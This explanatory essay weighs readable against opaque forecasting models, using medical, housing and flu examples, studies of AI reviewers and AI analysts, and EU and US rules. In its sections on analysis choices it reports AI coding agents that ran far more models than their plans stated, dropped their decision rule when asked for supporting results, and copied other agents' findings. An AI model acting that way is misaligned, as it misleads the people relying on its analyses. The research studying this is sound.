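In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The asthma error that London discusses was found in a less accurate system that wrote readable rules. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because patients with asthma usually received intensive care. The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same thing.

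The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the data with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient, plus a few for pairs of facts:

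risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₇(one pair of facts) + …

Each function f is a graph that people can inspect. The model had 46 graphs for single facts and ten for pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846.

The asthma graph again wrongly showed asthma lowering the risk. Two other graphs showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering it too, and Caruana's team suspected the same cause. The heart-rate graph exposed an oddity in the records. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients and between 40 and 120 for none, apparently because normal readings had been entered as zeros.

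An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but whether to do so depends on the model's purpose. In a talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unedited model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under ordinary care, and needs correcting only before doctors use it to choose treatments. The correction is also partly a guess, because most of the asthma patients in the data had intensive treatment, and no one can tell from their records how many would have died without it.

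This audit worked, but the error was easy to spot because any doctor would be suspicious of a graph in which asthma protects people from pneumonia. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion might have gone unnoticed. Even for chest pain, the team only suspected an error and still needed to investigate it.

### When seeing the formula made people worse

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps ordinary people. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. About half, chosen at random, saw the model's formula, and the rest saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same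 answer. In the simpler version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the opaque eight-fact version. On average, everyone would have done better by copying the model.

The crucial test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which is absurd with only one bedroom. People who could see the formula add this amount gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

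| Experiment | People | What was different | Were people who saw the formula worse at correcting the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People didn't have to guess the model's answer first | Yes (p < 0.001) |
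| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues think the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd layout. The last two experiments fit this explanation, since both changes drew attention back to the apartment. People may also have anchored on their own estimates of the model's price. In the first two experiments, those with the formula had just calculated the model's high price themselves. Those without it tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower price and stayed closer to it.

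The participants were online workers pricing one apartment at a time, which is quite different from an expert reviewing a model before anyone uses it. The researchers did review the formula in that way, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed apartments to exploit the flaw. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

A health department could therefore have an epidemiologist study its flu formula in September but not show the formula to whoever checks the weekly forecast. That person would probably do better if they wrote down their own estimate before seeing the forecast and got a warning whenever an input was outside its usual range.

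Later experiments haven't settled whether people can find a model's errors. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who saw how a bicycle rental model worked made somewhat smaller errors on average, but this was only a descriptive trend. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) introduces a more direct measure. It trained a bicycle model on data that underrepresented some conditions, then asked people to identify the ranges where the model was most wrong. The department could test its own reviewers similarly, using a flu model trained on data with very few cold weeks.

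### What human and AI reviewers catch

If AI systems write thousands of forecasting models, other AI systems will probably have to do much of the checking. Early results from checking with AI were poor. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues gave 103 teams of researchers seven hours each to check the code behind a published social science study. Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors. Teams that could use ChatGPT as they liked averaged 0.74, and teams that had to do everything through ChatGPT averaged 0.23.

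The last figure is out of date because the teams worked in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The middle figure is still worrying, because those teams could read everything themselves yet found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI.

AI agents have since become good at rerunning other people's work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), two agents reproduced a large share of the results from 54 papers when given the original data and code.

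*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a review of forecasting models. It used 72 projects in which graduate students had fitted explicit models to time series such as disease cases. Four versions of an AI reviewer built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the reports and code. The researchers compared the AI reviewers' comments with reviews by other students, which the course instructor had checked.

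Each AI reviewer raised only about a third of the problems that people had raised, and most of the points it made were new. The AI reviewers were good at finding code that ran smoothly but calculated the wrong thing, such as a disease model that counted recoveries instead of new infections, or code that used data in reverse order. People were better at questioning the model itself. They noticed that an epidemic with several waves required an extra group in the equations, or that one of the constants couldn't be determined from the data.

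The AI reviewers mostly checked code, and the people mostly checked assumptions. This division isn't strict, because what the AI looked for depended on its instructions. One version, given a checklist, criticized about 13 of 16 projects from one term for not comparing the students' model with a simple statistical one. The version without a checklist never mentioned this but was better at finding bugs. The researchers confirmed selected examples of the AI's extra findings, so some of the others may be false alarms.

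In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for checking code that human reviewers had ignored.

Other researchers plant errors in papers and count how many the AI finds. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, for about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, and its best system found about 72%. Results vary a lot with the kind of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one version of Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 27% of the citation errors.

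In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. A department that received such a list would need an expert to sort through it. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting something from a paper. Many of the worst flaws in forecasting models are also omissions, such as failing to include nurses catching flu in a hospital model.

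Using a different AI as the reviewer may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from a mix of viewpoints.

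### One dataset, many defensible models

A readable model can pass all these checks and still mislead people, because its author may have chosen it from many that would also pass. The table shows the probability of more than 1,000 flu admissions in four weeks under three growth assumptions and three values for the typical error, all using the same five weeks of data.

| Assumption | Error of 15% | Error of 25% | Error of 40% |
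|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 10% a week | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Admissions follow a straight line | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Growth slows to 5% a week | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

A hospital manager could publish the formula that gives 0.81 to get money for more beds, or the one that gives 0.36 to avoid a panic. Reviewers could follow either calculation line by line without learning that there were eight other formulas.

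Human researchers already reach different conclusions from the same data. When 29 teams analyzed whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. AI makes it much cheaper to try alternative analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents study whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Their instructions described some agents as believing that it does and others as believing the opposite, but they told all of the agents to be rigorous. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

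The two groups reported opposing results. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had used the same data. Scrambling the data to remove any real effect shrank the gap between the two groups but did not eliminate it.

Reviewers couldn't solve this problem by looking for bad analyses. Across four such questions, an AI reviewer passed 86% of the analyses. Human experts checked 40 of them, and a majority of the experts passed 78%. The bias was in which model was chosen, and the reviewers saw a summary of each chosen model, as a reader of a published paper would.

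Other studies found that what the user asks for affects an AI's conclusions more than what the AI is supposed to believe. For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. Calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to the agents' conclusions. But agents told to look for supporting results endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than skeptical agents, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected a third of the runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

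In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents the immigration question. Telling the agents that they held anti-immigration views didn't shift their estimates or conclusions overall. But when the prompt asked for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%. The estimates hardly changed, but the agent had dropped the rule for turning them into a conclusion.

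The length of the search may partly explain the disagreement about beliefs. In Miao's study, the two groups had almost identical results after their first ten models, but their results diverged as they tried more. Requiring the agents to pick a single model at the end widened the gap further. A similar gap could arise when an AI tries hundreds of flu formulas and submits only one.

A single decision often accounts for most of the variation between agents' results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents measure trends in stock trading. For trading volume, 95% of the variation between agents came from whether they counted dollars or shares. A reader who knows about that choice can judge it easily, but a finished formula shows only the option the agent chose.

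### Scoring, freezing and rebuilding

Miao and his colleagues propose reporting an *m-value*, the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. Only one of the nine flu forecasts above is as high as 0.81, so if all nine are equally reasonable, its m-value is 1/9, or about 0.11. To estimate m-values for real studies, they have AI agents run many analyses and record them all. Of the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, nearly three times the 5% expected if nobody had favored extreme results.

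Forecasters can also fix the model in advance and wait for the outcomes, a remedy most social scientists don't have. Suppose the true chance is 0.53 every week and the manager's formula keeps giving 0.81. Its expected Brier score is then (0.81 − 0.53)² ≈ 0.078 worse than an honest forecast's. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, about 80 independent forecasts would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but this won't catch a manager who picks a convenient formula only once.

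Writing a plan in advance isn't enough if the AI can ignore it. Alizadeh's agents all produced research plans. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run on average, but it ran 53. A department should therefore store the finished code where its author can't change it, along with the rule for acting on the forecast. In ERA's live trial, forecasts were submitted before the outcomes were known, which shows that developers can commit themselves in advance.

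For tests on past data, Bracher and Funk recommend rebuilding exactly what forecasters could have seen on each date. Researchers still regularly skip this step, although archives of dated health data exist and programmers have begun to write tools that fetch the data and save fixed copies for scoring. Agents' workspaces also need to be sealed off, because some agents in Gao and Xiao's trial runs found other agents' results and copied them.

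Having someone else rebuild a model from its description tests whether the description is complete. Alizadeh's team asked AI agents to reproduce 72 figures from a published study of immigration. When the agents had the original code, they matched every result it produced. When they had only the written methods, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% and 78% of the figures, respectively, but hardly ever matched the exact numbers. Much of the discrepancy came from four decisions about preparing the data, such as how to treat people who hadn't stated their income. These decisions were in the code but not in the paper or its supplement.

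Gao and Xiao go further by rerunning a study's analysis with every reasonable combination of choices. One agent lists the possible choices, and another rejects the invalid ones before anyone sees a result. A third runs all the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks its work. They applied this to ten published management studies, for tens of dollars each. The agents reproduced all the original estimates. The effects mostly kept their direction under the alternative choices, but in two studies no valid version kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result. Five of the papers contained claims of robustness that their own data didn't support.

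The people or agents who rebuild a model shouldn't see one another's versions first. Gao and Xiao found that written reviews from other AIs barely changed the spread of their 150 agents' answers. When the agents then read the five top-rated reports, their answers moved much closer together, largely because they imitated them. If agents agreed on a flu formula for that reason, a health department would learn very little from their agreement about whether the formula was sound.

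Even a thorough rebuild covers only the choices somebody thought to vary. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran's runs didn't fit the fixed list of categories, and that one of them changed a conclusion. Gao and Xiao's agents also tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had. For the flu formula, the department should ask someone who knows the hospitals to add to the AI's list of choices before the agents start rebuilding.

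## When high-stakes decisions justify a less accurate model

Checking a flu formula thoroughly takes time and money, and the formula may still predict less accurately than an opaque model. An explicit model is worth its loss of accuracy when

N × c < q × d × H

N is the number of decisions that depend on the forecast, and c is the added loss from error per decision. The chance of a serious hidden fault is q, and the harm it would do is H. The term d is how much more likely people are to catch the fault in time if the model is explicit.

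Suppose 200 hospitals use a department's flu forecasts each week for 50 weeks to decide whether to bring in extra nurses. If an explicit model costs the hospitals $5 more per decision than an opaque one, it costs them $50,000 more over the 10,000 decisions. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a fault that would leave the hospitals short of nurses in a severe winter, at a cost of $5 million. If the explicit model raises the chance of catching this fault by 30 percentage points, it saves 0.05 × 0.3 × $5 million = $75,000 on average, so the department should use it. If it raises the chance by only 10 points, it saves $25,000 and the opaque model is the better choice. The average saving equals the extra cost when the gain is 20 points.

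### Where the numbers would come from

The department can count the decisions, and it can estimate c from Brier scores. Suppose a hospital that is caught short pays $1,000 for emergency staff, while bringing in extra nurses beforehand costs between nothing and $1,000, depending on the hospital. Each hospital should bring them in when the forecast probability is higher than their cost divided by $1,000. If the hospitals' costs are spread evenly over that range, then

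average avoidable cost per decision = $1,000 × Brier score / 2

A Brier score that is worse by 0.01 therefore costs $5 per decision. The cost to a single hospital could be higher, or zero. A hospital that pays $500 for extra nurses brings them in whenever the probability is above 0.5, so it makes the same decision whether the forecast is 0.6 or 0.8.

A difference of 0.01 can take more than a thousand forecasts to detect, so the department may not know whether c is $5 or $0.

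To estimate d, researchers could plant the same faults in an explicit and an opaque model and give both to similar reviewers. Planted-error tests so far have mostly measured how many errors reviewers found in papers and code, not the difference between two kinds of model. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the formula sometimes corrected its errors less, so d can be negative.

The hardest term to estimate is q, because nobody keeps a register of serious faults in forecasting models. The table shows the expected saving for three guesses at q, again assuming a harm of $5 million.

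| Chance of a hidden fault | Saving if d is 0.1 | Saving if d is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 5% | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $150,000 |

At a cost of $50,000, the explicit model is clearly the better choice in only two of the six cases. The department could work out the break-even value of q, about 3.3% if d is 0.3, and then discuss only whether the true value is likely to be higher.

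The formula also assumes that both models are equally likely to contain a serious fault, but a short explicit model may leave out more and so be more likely to have one. If it has an 8% chance of a serious fault and reviewers would catch half of such faults, while the opaque model has a 5% chance and reviewers would catch a fifth, each model has a 4% chance of containing a serious fault that reviewers miss. The explicit model's higher chance of a fault then cancels its 30-point advantage in having faults caught.

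The number of decisions, N, matters less than it seems to, because a fault that affects every decision does more harm when there are more decisions. In the example, $5 million spread over 10,000 decisions is $500 each, so the department is comparing $5 with 0.05 × 0.3 × $500 = $7.50 per decision. A department with ten times as many hospitals would reach the same answer. But if the harm is a single event of fixed size, more decisions favor the more accurate model.

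### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only faults that reviewers find, but the people a decision affects can find mistakes too. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions about credit, insurance or jobs if they have no idea how an algorithm reached them. An explanation may also matter to people who wouldn't win an appeal. For example, parents may resent an agency that closes schools because of a number it can't explain, even if the number is right.

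Knowledge from the model can be useful elsewhere. If epidemiologists learn from a formula that school terms drive flu admissions, other states can use that finding, and the $75,000 does not include that benefit.

Finally, when many people use the same model, their errors can be correlated. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other US bank regulators also issued, advises banks to consider models together if they share assumptions, data or methods. If 20 states use unrelated flu models, each with a 5% chance of a serious fault, the models will almost never all fail in the same winter. If every state uses the same model, there is a 5% chance that they all get a faulty forecast at once, and then no state will have spare nurses to lend. Reusable formulas make this problem worse because their main attraction is that many people can adopt them.

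### A weather warning, a loan and a dam

Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, which limits how much harm a fault can do. Suppose a fault in a city's temperature forecasts costs $20,000 a day and forecasters find it from their daily scores within ten days. H is then only $200,000, and with the same q and d as before, an explicit model saves $3,000 on average. If the city makes 10,000 decisions using the forecasts, that saving justifies losing at most 30 cents per decision to lower accuracy. A fault that appears only in record heat could go unnoticed for much longer, because record days are rare.

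Appeals can make a less accurate model worthwhile for loans. Suppose a bank rejects 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 60 of those rejections (2%) depend on a wrong entry in the applicant's file. If the bank tells these applicants which entry counted against them and half notice the mistake, 30 get a corrected decision. At $1,000 each, the corrections are worth $30,000. Adding the $25,000 from the less favorable case above gives $55,000, which exceeds the $50,000 cost. But if the bank can also identify the decisive entry accurately with an opaque model, appeals give it no reason to prefer either model.

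Patients can question a diagnosis too, but mistakes in medicine often do far more harm. In the earlier illustration of London's argument, a readable test misses 30 more of every 1,000 cases of a disease. If one in ten of the people tested has the disease and a missed case does $10,000 of harm, the readable test does an extra $30 of harm per person, or $300,000 for 10,000 people. With a 5% chance of a $5 million fault, even perfect detection would save only $250,000, so no improvement in auditing could justify the readable test on these figures.

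A rare catastrophe might seem to be the strongest case for an explicit model, because H is so large. But a less accurate model may also be worse at predicting the catastrophe itself. Suppose a dam's owners want a warning before it fails. The explicit model lowers the chance of a timely warning by a, and a hidden fault in either model would prevent any warning. The explicit model is worthwhile if

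a × (expected damage) < q × d × (expected damage)

The damage cancels out of the comparison, so the number of people living below the dam doesn't affect which model is better. With q at 0.05 and d at 0.3, the explicit model is better only if it lowers the chance of a warning by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Measuring a difference of 1.5 points would require observing many dam failures, so the opaque model's supposed advantage is also a guess. Engineers can at least test the explicit model's parts. Anyone who worries that a very capable AI might mislead people on one important occasion should also use a much higher q for the AI than for the formula.

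### EU rules on transparency and explanation

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US rules on bank models and credit denials require an explicit model. They call for information about a system or reasons for a decision, and let organizations choose how to provide them.

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which developers must make "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it properly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, this duty starts on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI under the product laws listed in Annex I. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes credit scoring among the uses with the earlier date.

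The EU postponed these duties in July. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national systems for checking compliance, which had made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, so being able to "interpret" a system's output probably doesn't require tracing every calculation. A developer might comply with an opaque credit model and clear documentation of what its scores mean, how accurate they are and when to distrust them.

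The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a separate right to ask the organization that made a decision for an explanation, if they believe that a high-risk system contributed to the decision and that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure. The organization has to explain the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", but it doesn't have to disclose a formula. A weather forecast for a whole city wouldn't normally give anyone this right, but a loan refusal could.

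It isn't clear when the right takes effect. Under the amended *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and the postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so someone refused a loan today might struggle to rely on it before December 2027.

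### Reasons for denying credit in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an application to give specific principal reasons, either with the rejection or on request. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Reasons taken from a surrogate that doesn't match the lender's credit model could be false.

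With a simple points system, finding the reasons for a rejection takes only arithmetic. One method in the official commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. Suppose those averages were 220 for payment history, 150 for low debt and 80 for time in their job, and a rejected applicant got 210, 90 and 60. The gaps are 10, 60 and 20 points, so debt is the main reason and time in the job comes next.

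An opaque model makes this harder, because its inputs can interact in ways nobody has written down. Suppose it rejects applicants who have both high debt and a short time in their job, but accepts those with only one of these problems. If the lender tests the model by changing one input at a time, fixing either problem reverses the decision, so the test doesn't show which is the principal reason. If the lender could read the rule, it could tell the applicant that the combination led to the rejection.

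In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they couldn't excuse a failure to give reasons by pointing to technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The withdrawal didn't change Regulation B, and according to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau didn't question the content of any of the withdrawn documents in its notice.

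The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the three changes that took effect on July 21, none of which concerns the duty to explain decisions. One removes the test that allowed claims of discrimination based on a policy's effects. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), a column in a mortgage trade publication, reports that a new circular in May repeated the duty to explain decisions by complex algorithms. That duty comes from the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

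### US guidance on bank models

Banks also use models for purposes that no applicant sees, such as estimating losses in a recession. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other two regulators issued revised guidance on banks' models, replacing advice from 2011. The new guidance is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it.

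The regulators' approach is similar to the cost calculation. They expect more thorough checks where a model affects more of the business or serves a more important purpose, roughly a higher N or H. They treat complexity and reliance on many assumptions as sources of risk, much like a higher q. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent and have enough influence to get the model changed. This is meant to catch more faults, but it doesn't require a readable model.

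The regulators suggest that reviewers examine the theory underlying some models, but accept that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. Banks may also buy models without receiving the code, as long as they find out how the models work and compare the results with real outcomes.

The regulators exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic from this guidance, which would probably cover multiplying 780 by 1.1 four times. They also exclude generative AI, including the language models behind many AI forecasters, because it is changing so quickly. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

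In November the OCC went further with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may classify each use of AI by the consequences of failure and how much the AI can do without a person. Factors in that assessment include explainability and whether the bank can reverse the decision. The framework is not binding, but Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks usually follow such guidance closely.

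Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC's AI guidance for banks is too weak. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), one of its directors asks how a bank can call its processes credible if it can't explain why an AI model rejected someone. Regulation B still requires lenders to give reasons, so the practical question is whether examiners will check that those reasons are true. Better Markets wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse decision.

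### Running both kinds of model

A department can keep its more accurate, opaque forecast and still get some of the protection of an explicit model. Suppose it spends $30,000 a year running a formula beside the forecast and investigating large disagreements. If this raises the chance of catching the $5 million fault by 20 percentage points, it saves $50,000 on average, which is $20,000 more than it costs. If replacing the forecast with the formula brought the same gain but lost $50,000 through lower accuracy, the department would only break even.

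Some weather services already use neural networks alongside physical models. ECMWF has run a neural network called AIFS alongside its physical model since February 2025. In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI models, including an ensemble that pools forecasts from a neural network and a physical model. NOAA reported at the time that its main AI model predicted hurricanes' paths better than its physical model but their strength less well, which is a practical reason to keep both models.

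When the two kinds of model disagree, forecasters know to investigate, but not which one is wrong. Agreement can mislead them, because the two models usually share a starting estimate, and an error in it can affect both forecasts.

Health agencies also combine models, but they rely more on having many models than on examining each one. Teams that send flu forecasts to the CDC describe their methods briefly and can use opaque models. Taking the median protects the ensemble from a single bad entry. If three models predict 950, 1,020 and 1,142 admissions and a bug turns the last figure into 11,420, the median stays at 1,020, while the average jumps from 1,037 to 4,463. The median doesn't help when most teams make the same mistake, such as trusting an incomplete hospital report.

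The CDC also acted on poor scores during the pandemic, when it stopped publishing the ensemble's forecasts of COVID-19 cases because the real numbers too often fell outside the predicted ranges. It continued to publish forecasts of hospital admissions and deaths.

Health agencies depend much more on explicit models when they choose between policies. In the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which several American universities set up with the CDC's support, teams estimated what would happen under different assumptions about vaccination and new variants. Most teams used models of how the disease spreads, because they needed a model with a variable that a vaccination campaign could change. The CDC's vaccine advisers considered these projections when deciding who should be offered boosters.
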